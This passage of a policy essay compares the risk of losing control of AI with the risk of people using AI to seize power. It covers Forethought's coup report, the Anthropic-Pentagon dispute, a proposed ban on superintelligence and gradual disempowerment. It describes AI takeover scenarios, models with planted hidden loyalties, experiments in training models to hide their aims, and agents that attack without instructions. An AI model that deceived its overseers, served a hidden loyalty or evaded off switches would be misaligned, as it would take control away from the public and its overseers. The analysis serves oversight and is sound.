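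To measure ability, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score. Predicting text is also a different skill from outwitting people, so the score alone does not measure how far a model surpasses them.

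Altman and Brockman do not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called a few hours earlier for a law that would let public authorities block dangerous models. The OpenAI memo matters mainly because the head of a leading developer accepts that some AI might be too capable to build even if it were aligned. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is some evidence that the company will slow down for safety, but OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose.

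### How likely, how soon and how permanent

People who work on AI disagree sharply about how likely humans are to lose control of it. In September 2026 Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Both supported the Sanders-Casar bill, so they aren't representative of their colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing the same year, still expected people to keep control.

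Amodei falls between them. In a November essay that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that he would stop if he changed his mind. He wanted to slow down but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That reason makes sense only if the first builder can control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it can't, an authoritarian state would gain nothing by building it first. A ban deserves priority over almost any reform of companies and governments if Scholz's estimate is right, but the reforms should come first if Narayanan and Kapoor's is.

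Timing also affects the order. A legislature can spend the next few years on liability, police use of AI and corporate power and still ban superintelligence in time if it is decades away, but not if it is two years away. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he expects society to face the question "soon". Roll Call still described superintelligence as theoretical in September. But lawmakers would need to act well before they were certain, because hiring inspectors for a new department and negotiating a treaty both take time.

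A short delay is much less dangerous if people can undo the damage. People regained control after the July attack, although Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Engineers usually make technology safer by studying its failures, and they can do the same with agents they can still switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method would fail with superintelligence because nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. Their case for controlling AI first therefore relies largely on the harm being permanent, so they would have to compare loss of control with any other outcome that might be permanent, such as a dictatorship that used AI to make revolt impossible.

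### Who would enforce a ban

A ban on creating superintelligence has to restrain people, some of them very powerful, because a superintelligence will not obey it. Prosecutors might have to seek the dissolution of one of the world's richest companies while working for a president who might want that company to win a race with China. The week the bill was introduced, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

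The length of the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would depend heavily on who was in charge. A president who opposed the pause could fill the new department with industry allies, who would write lax rules and end it, while one who wanted to punish the industry could leave posts empty and prolong it indefinitely. Governments can also break their own laws, as Australia's did when its Robodebt scheme sent bills to hundreds of thousands of people. A secret military project to build superintelligence would be harder to uncover than those bills were.

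The same problem exists between countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under such an agreement, somebody would have to inspect data centres in both the United States and China, and each government would have to trust the results.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it requires far less of institutions than a general reform of corporate and state power. The agenda of Brennan and colleagues, for example, would require thousands of organisations to change how they behave. A ban on the largest training runs would at first affect only the few companies with enough chips, and an inspector could count chips without judging whether an employer had treated someone fairly. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under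 water and in space without first reforming one another's governments. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections.

This reply works as long as dangerous systems need huge data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually let more dangerous systems through. Lowering it would extend the rules to smaller companies and eventually universities. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit as low as eight chips because nobody knows where the danger begins. Inspectors enforcing this limit would need access to many private server rooms, and somebody would have to keep them from abusing their power.

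## The case that humans seizing power with AI is as grave as losing control of AI

Like extinction, a dictatorship might be impossible to undo if the dictator could rely on AI in place of soldiers and officials. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In this report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

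In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Davidson ranked such coups second in importance to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. He thought extra work on coups might still do more good, because so few people study them. Another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. That figure can only be a considered guess, because nobody has ever staged such a coup.

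### The people a ruler needs

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, sometimes with only a few battalions. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how a minority can succeed. Soldiers do not want to shoot each other, so each tries to join the side that will win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, even soldiers who dislike the plotters conclude that resistance is hopeless, and their silence convinces others.

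Established democracies are hard to overthrow by coup. Their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so they probably wouldn't follow a general who announced a coup. Plotters also need the rest of society to cooperate afterwards. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one.

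An elected leader can also dismantle a democracy by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removing checks on his power one by one. Scholars call this an executive coup, and Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest case. Such a leader still needs thousands of people to carry out his policies, so he has to offer them a cause they can believe in. Officials who stop believing in it can work slowly, leak documents or resign.

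### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors that could remove the protection of needing many people's cooperation to seize power. The first is AI workforces that are loyal to a single leader. Suppose tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robots that can replace infantry. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the commander but never specify which comes first, so some of them obey when he orders them to surround parliament.

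American law might permit a robot army loyal to the president. Davidson says the framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military but wrote no rule about robots. A tenth of the robots might be enough if they obeyed him and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Loyal AI would also be useful to him outside the army. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI officials, a leader could enforce every minor rule against his opponents while ignoring his friends' offences.

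An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users but favouring somebody else at a decisive moment. A human spy does the same, but one compromised model can run as thousands of copies. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely people to plant such a loyalty. At present they would need the help of skilled employees, who might object or tell someone. They would need less help if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. By April 2025, researchers had run experiments in which they trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was still basic and easy to discover. Detection may not keep up, because outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing and may not be allowed to examine its models closely.

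Exclusive access to the most capable AI is the remaining risk factor. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to expose and resist him. But the number of frontier developers may shrink as costs rise, and a company that automates its own research might pull far ahead. A government might merge the leading projects to protect them from spies. Inside each project, managers may have good safety reasons to let only a few people use an AI that can design weapons or break into networks. A chief executive or a president could then demand access, with no one monitoring how he used it.

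The three factors reinforce each other. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a president and a handful of officials keep the best hacking AI for themselves while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses the AI to disable some of the robots and take command of the others. In another, the head of a company secretly makes an army of small drones in automated factories, where there are no human workers who might inform the police.

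### The same steps with a different winner

An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover begin in the same way. Somebody builds AI that is better than human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Armies and governments come to depend on it, or it becomes capable enough to defeat them from outside. The AI then overcomes anyone who resists. In a takeover, it seizes power for its own aims because its developer failed to align it, whereas in a coup it seizes power for the person who controls it.

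Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but can make a human coup easier. A general with ten thousand armed drones would be foolish to rely on them if he suspected that they might ignore his orders or turn on him. Once engineers have shown that the drones always obey, a loss of control is less likely, but the drones are also far more useful for a coup.

When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem, Davidson replied that a president might stage a successful coup with robots that only seemed aligned, then lose power to them. Solving alignment would then change who ruled in the end but wouldn't prevent the coup. Davidson accepted that solving alignment would make a coup more likely if leaders would otherwise have known that their systems were unreliable. His reply is reasonable but depends on leaders being easy to fool. A cautious general who had seen AI agents attack a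 company without instructions might well wait for proof that the robots were aligned.

### Obedience and accountability

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, so that it won't help anyone seize power illegitimately. A robot soldier would then behave as a conscientious human soldier does. However, to refuse a commander's orders, an AI has to judge which ones are lawful, and people who fear loss of control do not want powerful AI systems overruling humans.

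The law is also least clear when it matters most, such as during a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court might each accuse the other of acting illegally. The developers could train the robots to defer to a committee of legal experts, but the committee could then stage a coup itself. If the robots instead relied on their own reading of the law, they might act on a loophole that no human had noticed. The Forethought researchers have no complete answer and mainly recommend testing systems on a huge range of strange cases before deployment.

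The conflict is less severe if the only way the system may disobey is by refusing to act. A drone that stays on the ground when its commander orders it to fire on a crowd doesn't help him seize power, and it doesn't take any power for itself. Engineers could allow it to refuse such orders and still ensure that people can shut it down. The report suggests a remote off switch that works whatever the AI "decides", which would help against both dangers. Several people should share control of the switch, since one person who could disable an army would be very powerful. The report also suggests having AI systems alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup, but this is riskier because the system would have to act on its own suspicions.

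### Remedies for one danger or both

Most of the other remedies in the report would also reduce the risk of losing control. The exceptions mainly concern how many people and organisations should have powerful AI.

| Remedy | How it hinders a coup | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden aims | Auditors may discover that a model favours one person | Lower risk, since auditors may also find aims that nobody intended |
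| Security that binds even executives | Nobody can secretly alter a model or remove its safeguards | Lower risk, since an AI system would also find it harder to tamper with models or escape |
| Disclosure and outside oversight of frontier projects | Other people learn what a project can do in time to intervene | Lower risk, for the same reason |
| Divided command of military AI | No single person controls enough robots for a coup | Little effect unless the commanders can also stop the robots |
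| Several suppliers of military AI | One company's hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole army | Mixed, since the systems can check each other but suppliers may compete by cutting tests |
| Shared access to powerful AI | Opponents have tools as good as the plotter's | Mixed, since more experts can study the AI but more people can misuse it or lose control of it |
| Avoiding a single national AI project | No project has an overwhelming lead | Possibly higher risk, since one project might have less reason to rush |

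Audits help guard against both human power grabs and loss of control of AI, because an auditor can look for a concealed aim without knowing whether an executive put it there or it arose by accident. Funding research on how to detect hidden loyalties therefore also supports alignment.

Sharing access to AI is harder to get right. Forethought recommends different rules for different abilities. AI that gives good political or strategic advice should generally be public. AI that can break into computers should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons. Forethought insists only that no single person or group should have sole access to a dangerous ability. This is a sensible compromise, though sharing an ability with more people, even trusted ones, makes it easier to steal.

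They also admit that merging the leading projects could slow the race between developers, fund more safety work and make models harder to steal. They would still avoid a merger unless other risks made it necessary, and they want the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any merged project. Someone who shares the fears of Yudkowsky and Soares might favor merging the projects.

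A leader determined to seize power could abolish many of these safeguards along the way. The researchers reply that many usurpers are opportunists, who would never plan a coup but might attempt one if they had sole control of an army of robots. They also expect some safeguards to be hard for one person to remove, such as the contract between a government and its AI supplier, which neither can rewrite alone.

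### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested that expectation. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the department) that the department was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. But Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that these limits were in both the contract and the model's safeguards. The department wanted permission to use Claude "for any lawful purpose".

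On 26 February, Amodei said that his company "cannot in good conscience accede". He had different reasons for his limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought current AI was too unreliable for such weapons, a problem that better engineering could eventually fix, whereas mass surveillance would become more dangerous as AI improved. The same day, more than 100 Google employees asked their own company for similar limits. Employees could no longer apply this kind of pressure if AI systems replaced them.

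President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products might endanger government systems. The department issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the department had punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

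Judge Lin had interpreted a definition that centred on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The appeals court in Washington was applying a broader law, which covered any person who might disrupt or manipulate how a system works. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, she argued that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

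The department had reason to worry. PJ Media notes that, according to the court's record, Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. An officer who needs an answer during an attack cannot rely on a tool that might decline a lawful request. But the department was objecting to the ability that the Forethought researchers want AI to have, because an AI system that cannot refuse its user cannot refuse to help with a coup. It is also fair to ask why the unelected head of a private company should decide what an army may do.

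The dispute weakens the case for relying on contracts. As the Forethought researchers had predicted, the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. Having several suppliers protects an army from one company's hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier for the army to replace a supplier that refuses its demands. If a law applied the same limits to every supplier, the army could not avoid them by switching.

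### Laws for governments that use AI

Governments often exempt their own most dangerous uses of AI from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across the economy, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. If the police used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. Armies must still obey other laws, but the Act would not require anyone to test whether a battalion of robots took orders from one person.

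*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei in June 2026, proposes several limits on governments. Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers as well as to their commanders, and a court or legal panel might hold an off switch. Amodei would allow such weapons against foreign enemies but ban them inside the country, including for police work. He also wants to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. The government can legally do this now, and AI could use the results to infer intimate details of millions of people's lives. Anyone facing a government investigation or lawsuit would have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government was using against them.

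These proposals fit the danger well because they restrict only the uses that would help a usurper most. Amodei acknowledges that companies can also seize power, citing the East India Company, but his proposals for preventing this are much less specific. He recommends more separation of powers inside AI companies and offers as an example Anthropic's trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. In the same essay, he proposes compulsory tests of frontier models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The list does not include a model's hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive, though an evaluator might discover one while testing for loss of control.

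*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, would require the US president to get Congress's permission before using AI in certain areas of government. Congress would list these "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and ban AI from them by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to tell Congress how the system worked, what safeguards it had and who could operate it. Congress could demand changes and would then vote on an ordinary law permitting only that system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that helped them, could face criminal penalties. Testing would be exempt, as would narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace large numbers of civil servants.

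O'Keefe gives the example of an AI system that combines camera footage, mortgage applications and data bought from companies to find crimes nobody has noticed, probably thousands of them. A malicious government could use it to investigate the opposition but not its own supporters, and the victims would find it very hard to prove that prosecutors had singled them out. Training the system to obey the law would not prevent this, since every prosecution might be legal. A human prosecutor can be ashamed of such work. O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to examine an AI system's general character, as senators examine a nominee for high office.

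O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and deadlocked and lacks technical knowledge. He suggests a new office of experts, with separate staff for each party, and argues that automating the government without Congress would be worse. Deadlock would be safe under his plan, because the ban would remain until Congress agreed to lift it. The more serious weakness is that a president whose party controls both chambers might get approval for a system that served his own interests. Congress would also have to enact the ban first, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

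### How likely, how bad and how permanent

The Forethought researchers say that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Nobody has built a robot that can fully replace a soldier, and Davidson expected strategic planning to develop more slowly than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A sceptic can therefore dismiss coups for the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss superintelligence.

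The abilities a usurper would need from AI are developing at different speeds, however. Davidson recalled an unpublished experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum were more persuasive than nearly all human ones. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the cyberattack capabilities of one of his company's models had shown AI to be a tool of national strategic importance. He has an interest in saying so, but the attack on Hugging Face a month later was evidence for his claim. Less dramatic routes to power also require much less of AI. O'Keefe's prosecution system would need only an AI that can work through large numbers of documents and a government willing to misuse it.

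A stronger objection is that dictators have always eventually died or lost power, whereas extinction is permanent. The Forethought researchers answer that a dictator could use AI to replace the people who usually bring dictators down, even his closest allies, and that AI systems could continue to pursue his goals long after his death. If he ruled the country with the most advanced AI, he might come to dominate every other country, leaving no outside power to help overthrow him.

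That answer makes a permanent tyranny possible but not certain, and the difference affects the comparison. If a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, a 10% chance of one would be as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. If people had an even chance of overthrowing it fairly soon, the equivalent chance of extinction would fall to about 2.5%, ignoring what they suffered in the meantime. Coups would still be the graver danger for someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, but not for someone who puts it at 50%.

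A usurper who relies on AI has to let AI systems control weapons, and he cannot have many humans supervising them, because most would oppose him. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, he would have removed the people best placed to stop them. This weakens the argument that a coup would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers.

A leader could also use fear of a coup as an excuse to carry one out. A president might warn that the head of an AI company was planning to seize power, then put every frontier project under an agency the president controlled and appoint allies as its auditors. Fear of foreign dictators can have a similar effect. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. A government that believed this would be tempted to rush autonomous weapons into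 service before anyone had checked whose orders they would follow. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead together, and would require each to reject AI-powered repression at home.

A useful test of a remedy is whether it would also bind the people proposing it. An audit by both political parties would constrain a president in a way that an audit by the president's friends would not. The Forethought researchers hope that powerful people will accept such rules because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This reason applies only to people who are unsure of winning, so the rules will be easier to agree on while no company or government has a clear lead.

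## The case that the two problems need each other's solutions

Some people who fear both abuses of power and uncontrolled AI think ranking the two dangers is a mistake. They make three arguments, which are easy to confuse. The common-cause argument is that the same pressures on companies and governments produce both kinds of harm. The causal-chain argument is that today's harms damage the institutions that will have to deal with later ones. The joint-necessity argument is that a good future requires both AI that people can control and controllers who answer to the public. Someone can consistently accept any one of these and reject the other two.

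### Common causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay for *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that present and future harms have the same root causes. The two academics had helped write the extinction statement and collect its signatures, and they were answering the charge that it distracted people from present harms.

One root is that engineers do not know how to make an AI system behave exactly as they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of software that was meant to allocate health care to the patients who needed it most. It estimated patients' needs from how much their past care had cost. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated how ill they were. Its designers did not intend it to discriminate, but they gave it a goal slightly different from what they wanted. The same mistake in a far more capable system could do far more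 harm.

Another cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax administration replaced human judgement with automated risk profiles to save effort, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Brauner and Chan expect similar pressures to make organisations hand over factories, management and even armies to AI before anyone can make it reliable.

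Their list should also include secrecy. Robodebt lasted for years partly because legal warnings and rulings stayed private. A developer that hid a worrying test result could likewise continue a training run that it ought to stop.

Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both dangers: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human supervision of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They point out that auditors have already found bias in face recognition and could later discover systems that evade human control or copy themselves.

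Two problems with the same cause may still need different solutions. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so quitting lowers the risk of both, but no single operation treats both diseases. The designers of the health care software could have chosen a better measure of illness, but that would not have helped anyone control an agent that hides what it is doing. Brauner and Chan accept that work to reduce present harms sometimes differs from work to prevent extinction.

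Not all the causes appear in every case. Robodebt's software did exactly what officials wanted, and the department that ran it had no competitors. Weak accountability is the most consistent cause, but even perfect accountability would not prevent a loss of control if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that caution cannot make up for missing knowledge. The common-cause argument works best for disasters that more care could have prevented.

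### Causal chains

A present harm might also make a later one more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that the AI of its time was already an existential risk factor, a concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor is a situation that raises the chance of a catastrophe destroying humanity's prospects, or leaves people less able to respond to one, but would not itself be that catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could drive them to build or use more terrible weapons.

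One of their chains starts with social media algorithms, which favour posts that provoke anger because angry people keep reading. Voters become more polarised and elect politicians who refuse to compromise, so the legislature struggles to pass any important law, including one on dangerous AI. In another chain, rivalry between countries or companies encourages developers to cut corners on safety. If they are still doing so when somebody builds AI as capable as a human, the result could be catastrophic.

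Technology companies can also put pressure on the governments that are supposed to regulate them. When Australia proposed a law in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The companies and the government eventually reached an agreement. Some international institutions are weaker still. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's comparison that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant.

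Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered these chains as a hypothesis. They diagrammed the links but did not estimate their strength, and they chose not to weigh how AI might reduce existential risk. Long chains are also less likely than they sound. If each of four links has an even chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 6% chance, although a society may face many such chains at once.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that harms like these could add up to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligence. She contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the more familiar "decisive" one, in which a misaligned superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems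 minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

She illustrates the idea with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Because of fake videos, people distrust the news and each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same cyberattack within weeks.

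Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as when an outbreak of COVID-19 in one region soon disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Connections also let undamaged regions send help, and survivors would still have books, tools and skills that earlier societies lacked.

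Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people who see their jobs or rights disappearing may organise, change the government or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI exists. He overstates a little when he says that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse, because she allows for partial recoveries. But he is right that a forecast of decline has to explain why resistance fails. One possible reason is that it comes too slowly, as it did for Robodebt's victims.

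Kasirzadeh concludes that the two kinds of risk need different but complementary forms of oversight. She wants central, international supervision of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who monitor particular sectors and share what they learn. Financial regulators already look for dangers to the whole banking system in a similar way. The network would be useful even if civilisation were never close to collapse, because its members could also catch ordinary failures.

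However, people who care about present harms should be wary of relying heavily on the argument that those harms increase existential risk. A man arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match deserves justice whether or not his arrest makes a future AI treaty less likely. If lawmakers cared about present harms only because of that risk, they would concentrate on polarisation and arms races and might ignore him.

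### Control and accountability multiplied

The joint-necessity argument would hold even if the two dangers had no common causes and present harms had no effect on later ones. Engineers might make AI perfectly obedient to a dictator, or honest regulators might oversee AI that nobody can control. Avoiding both outcomes requires both controllable AI and responsible people in charge of it.

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, makes the argument more precise. Let *c* be the chance that AI stays controllable, and *a* the chance that the people who control it are accountable to everyone else. If these are independent, the chance of a good outcome is *P* = *c* × *a*.

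| Case | *c* | *a* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Better control only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Better accountability only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Both improvements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Better control, worse accountability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

Either improvement alone adds 0.15 to the chance of a good outcome, but the two together add 0.39, more than twice as much. The improvements are therefore complements. Accountable controllers do good only if they can control their AI, so progress on control makes accountability more valuable, and progress on accountability makes control more valuable.

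The two can still deserve different amounts of effort. Suppose *c* is only 0.05, which is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares are about present methods, and *a* is 0.5. Raising *a* by 0.3 would add 0.015 to *P*, while raising *c* by 0.3 would add 0.15, ten times as much. A pessimist about alignment can therefore agree that control and accountability are complements and still spend nearly all the available money on control. Someone who is confident of control has reason to spend it on accountability instead.

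The last row of the table should concern both sides because it shows that progress on one problem can be outweighed by a setback on the other. If a safety measure raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.8 but reduces *a* from 0.5 to 0.3, perhaps because only a few giant companies can afford to comply, the chance of a good outcome falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. The measure would improve that chance only if *a* stayed above about 0.31.

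The model also assumes that every bad outcome is equally bad, which many people would dispute. Suppose that controllable AI in unaccountable hands is half as good as a good outcome, and that losing control has no value. From the same starting point, raising *c* to 0.8 improves the expected result by 0.225, while raising *a* to 0.8 improves it by only 0.075. Control and accountability are still complements, but the gain from improving control is three times as large.

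Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. If haste damages both control and accountability, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance of a reckless race between developers, and *c* and *a* are both 0.2 with a race and 0.8 without one. Their averages are still 0.5, but *P* is 0.34, the average of 0.04 and 0.64. Preventing the race would raise *P* to 0.64. A common cause is therefore an unusually good target if lawmakers can remove it. But success on one problem can also make the other harder, since better alignment may make an AI-enabled coup easier.

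### How people could lose power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can protest or refuse to cooperate. Even ideas need living people to spread them, so a belief that led its followers to starve would tend to disappear. AI could remove all these constraints.

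Suppose an accountancy firm replaces its junior staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A few years later it replaces the managers too, because waiting for their approval slows the AI down. Each decision is sensible, and a firm that refused might go bankrupt. But if most firms do the same, people earn less and have less say in what the economy produces. The government then gets its revenue mainly from AI companies, so it has less reason to care what citizens want, just as some governments funded by oil can neglect their people. AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, which gives the government new ways to influence citizens and makes it harder for them to organise.

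These changes can reinforce each other. A government that needs its citizens less has less reason to tax the AI companies for the citizens' benefit, and people with less money have less influence over the next election. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an intermediate stage in which workers compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone.

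Kulveit and colleagues make the controversial claim that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if your personal AI were perfectly loyal to you. Wiblin pointed out that if humans own all the AI, the profits still go to humans.

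*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, develops that objection. The writer agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that shareholders would receive the profits and their AI advisers could invest the money. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Media companies would still have to please human customers, who would have most of the money.

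The essay also considers how the people at the top could lose power. A president with an honest, superintelligent adviser would learn that he was about to become irrelevant and would have good reason to prevent it. He might need to cooperate with only a few dozen other people, such as foreign leaders and the heads of AI companies. The essay therefore estimates that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Because the process would be slow, people would also have time to respond.

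Kulveit replied that property and taxation depend on the state, which might itself stop serving people. Whoever produces most of a society's culture also shapes what its customers want, so customers are a weak check. He also doubted that leaders control large institutions as fully as the critic assumed. He thought an institution's AI systems would serve the institution, and that the person nominally in charge might become like the British monarch, who has little power to spend the taxes officials collect in his name.

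The monarchy is an awkward example for him, because British kings did not lose their power without noticing. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was overthrown in a revolution. Powerful people usually see threats to their position and resist them. The critic therefore has the stronger argument about presidents and chief executives, but it should do little to reassure people who own few shares and command nobody. On the essay's own account, competition could leave a small elite with almost all the power even if none of them set out to seize it. If so, aligned AI would not be enough to protect most people.

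Some participants in an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, disagreed about whether better engineering could prevent gradual disempowerment. One called current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient". Another thought that corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, would prevent it. Corrigibility would make it easier to change course, but somebody would still need the authority to order the change, and a company profiting from the old course might refuse to give the order.

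*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting gives citizens real power as long as officials have to respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues fear that officials might stop respecting it once they no longer need citizens' work or taxes. This is a prediction about human institutions, and automation doesn't make it inevitable. A country could protect its courts and elections while it still depended on its workers.

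*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. This definition helps separate dangerous dependence from the ordinary kind. People depend on pilots and surgeons without losing their power over aviation or medicine. Likewise, a country could leave most of its administration to AI and remain free if voters could replace the government and the new government could change or switch off the systems. This would require both accountable institutions, so that voters could remove the government, and controllable AI, so that the new government could carry out its promises.

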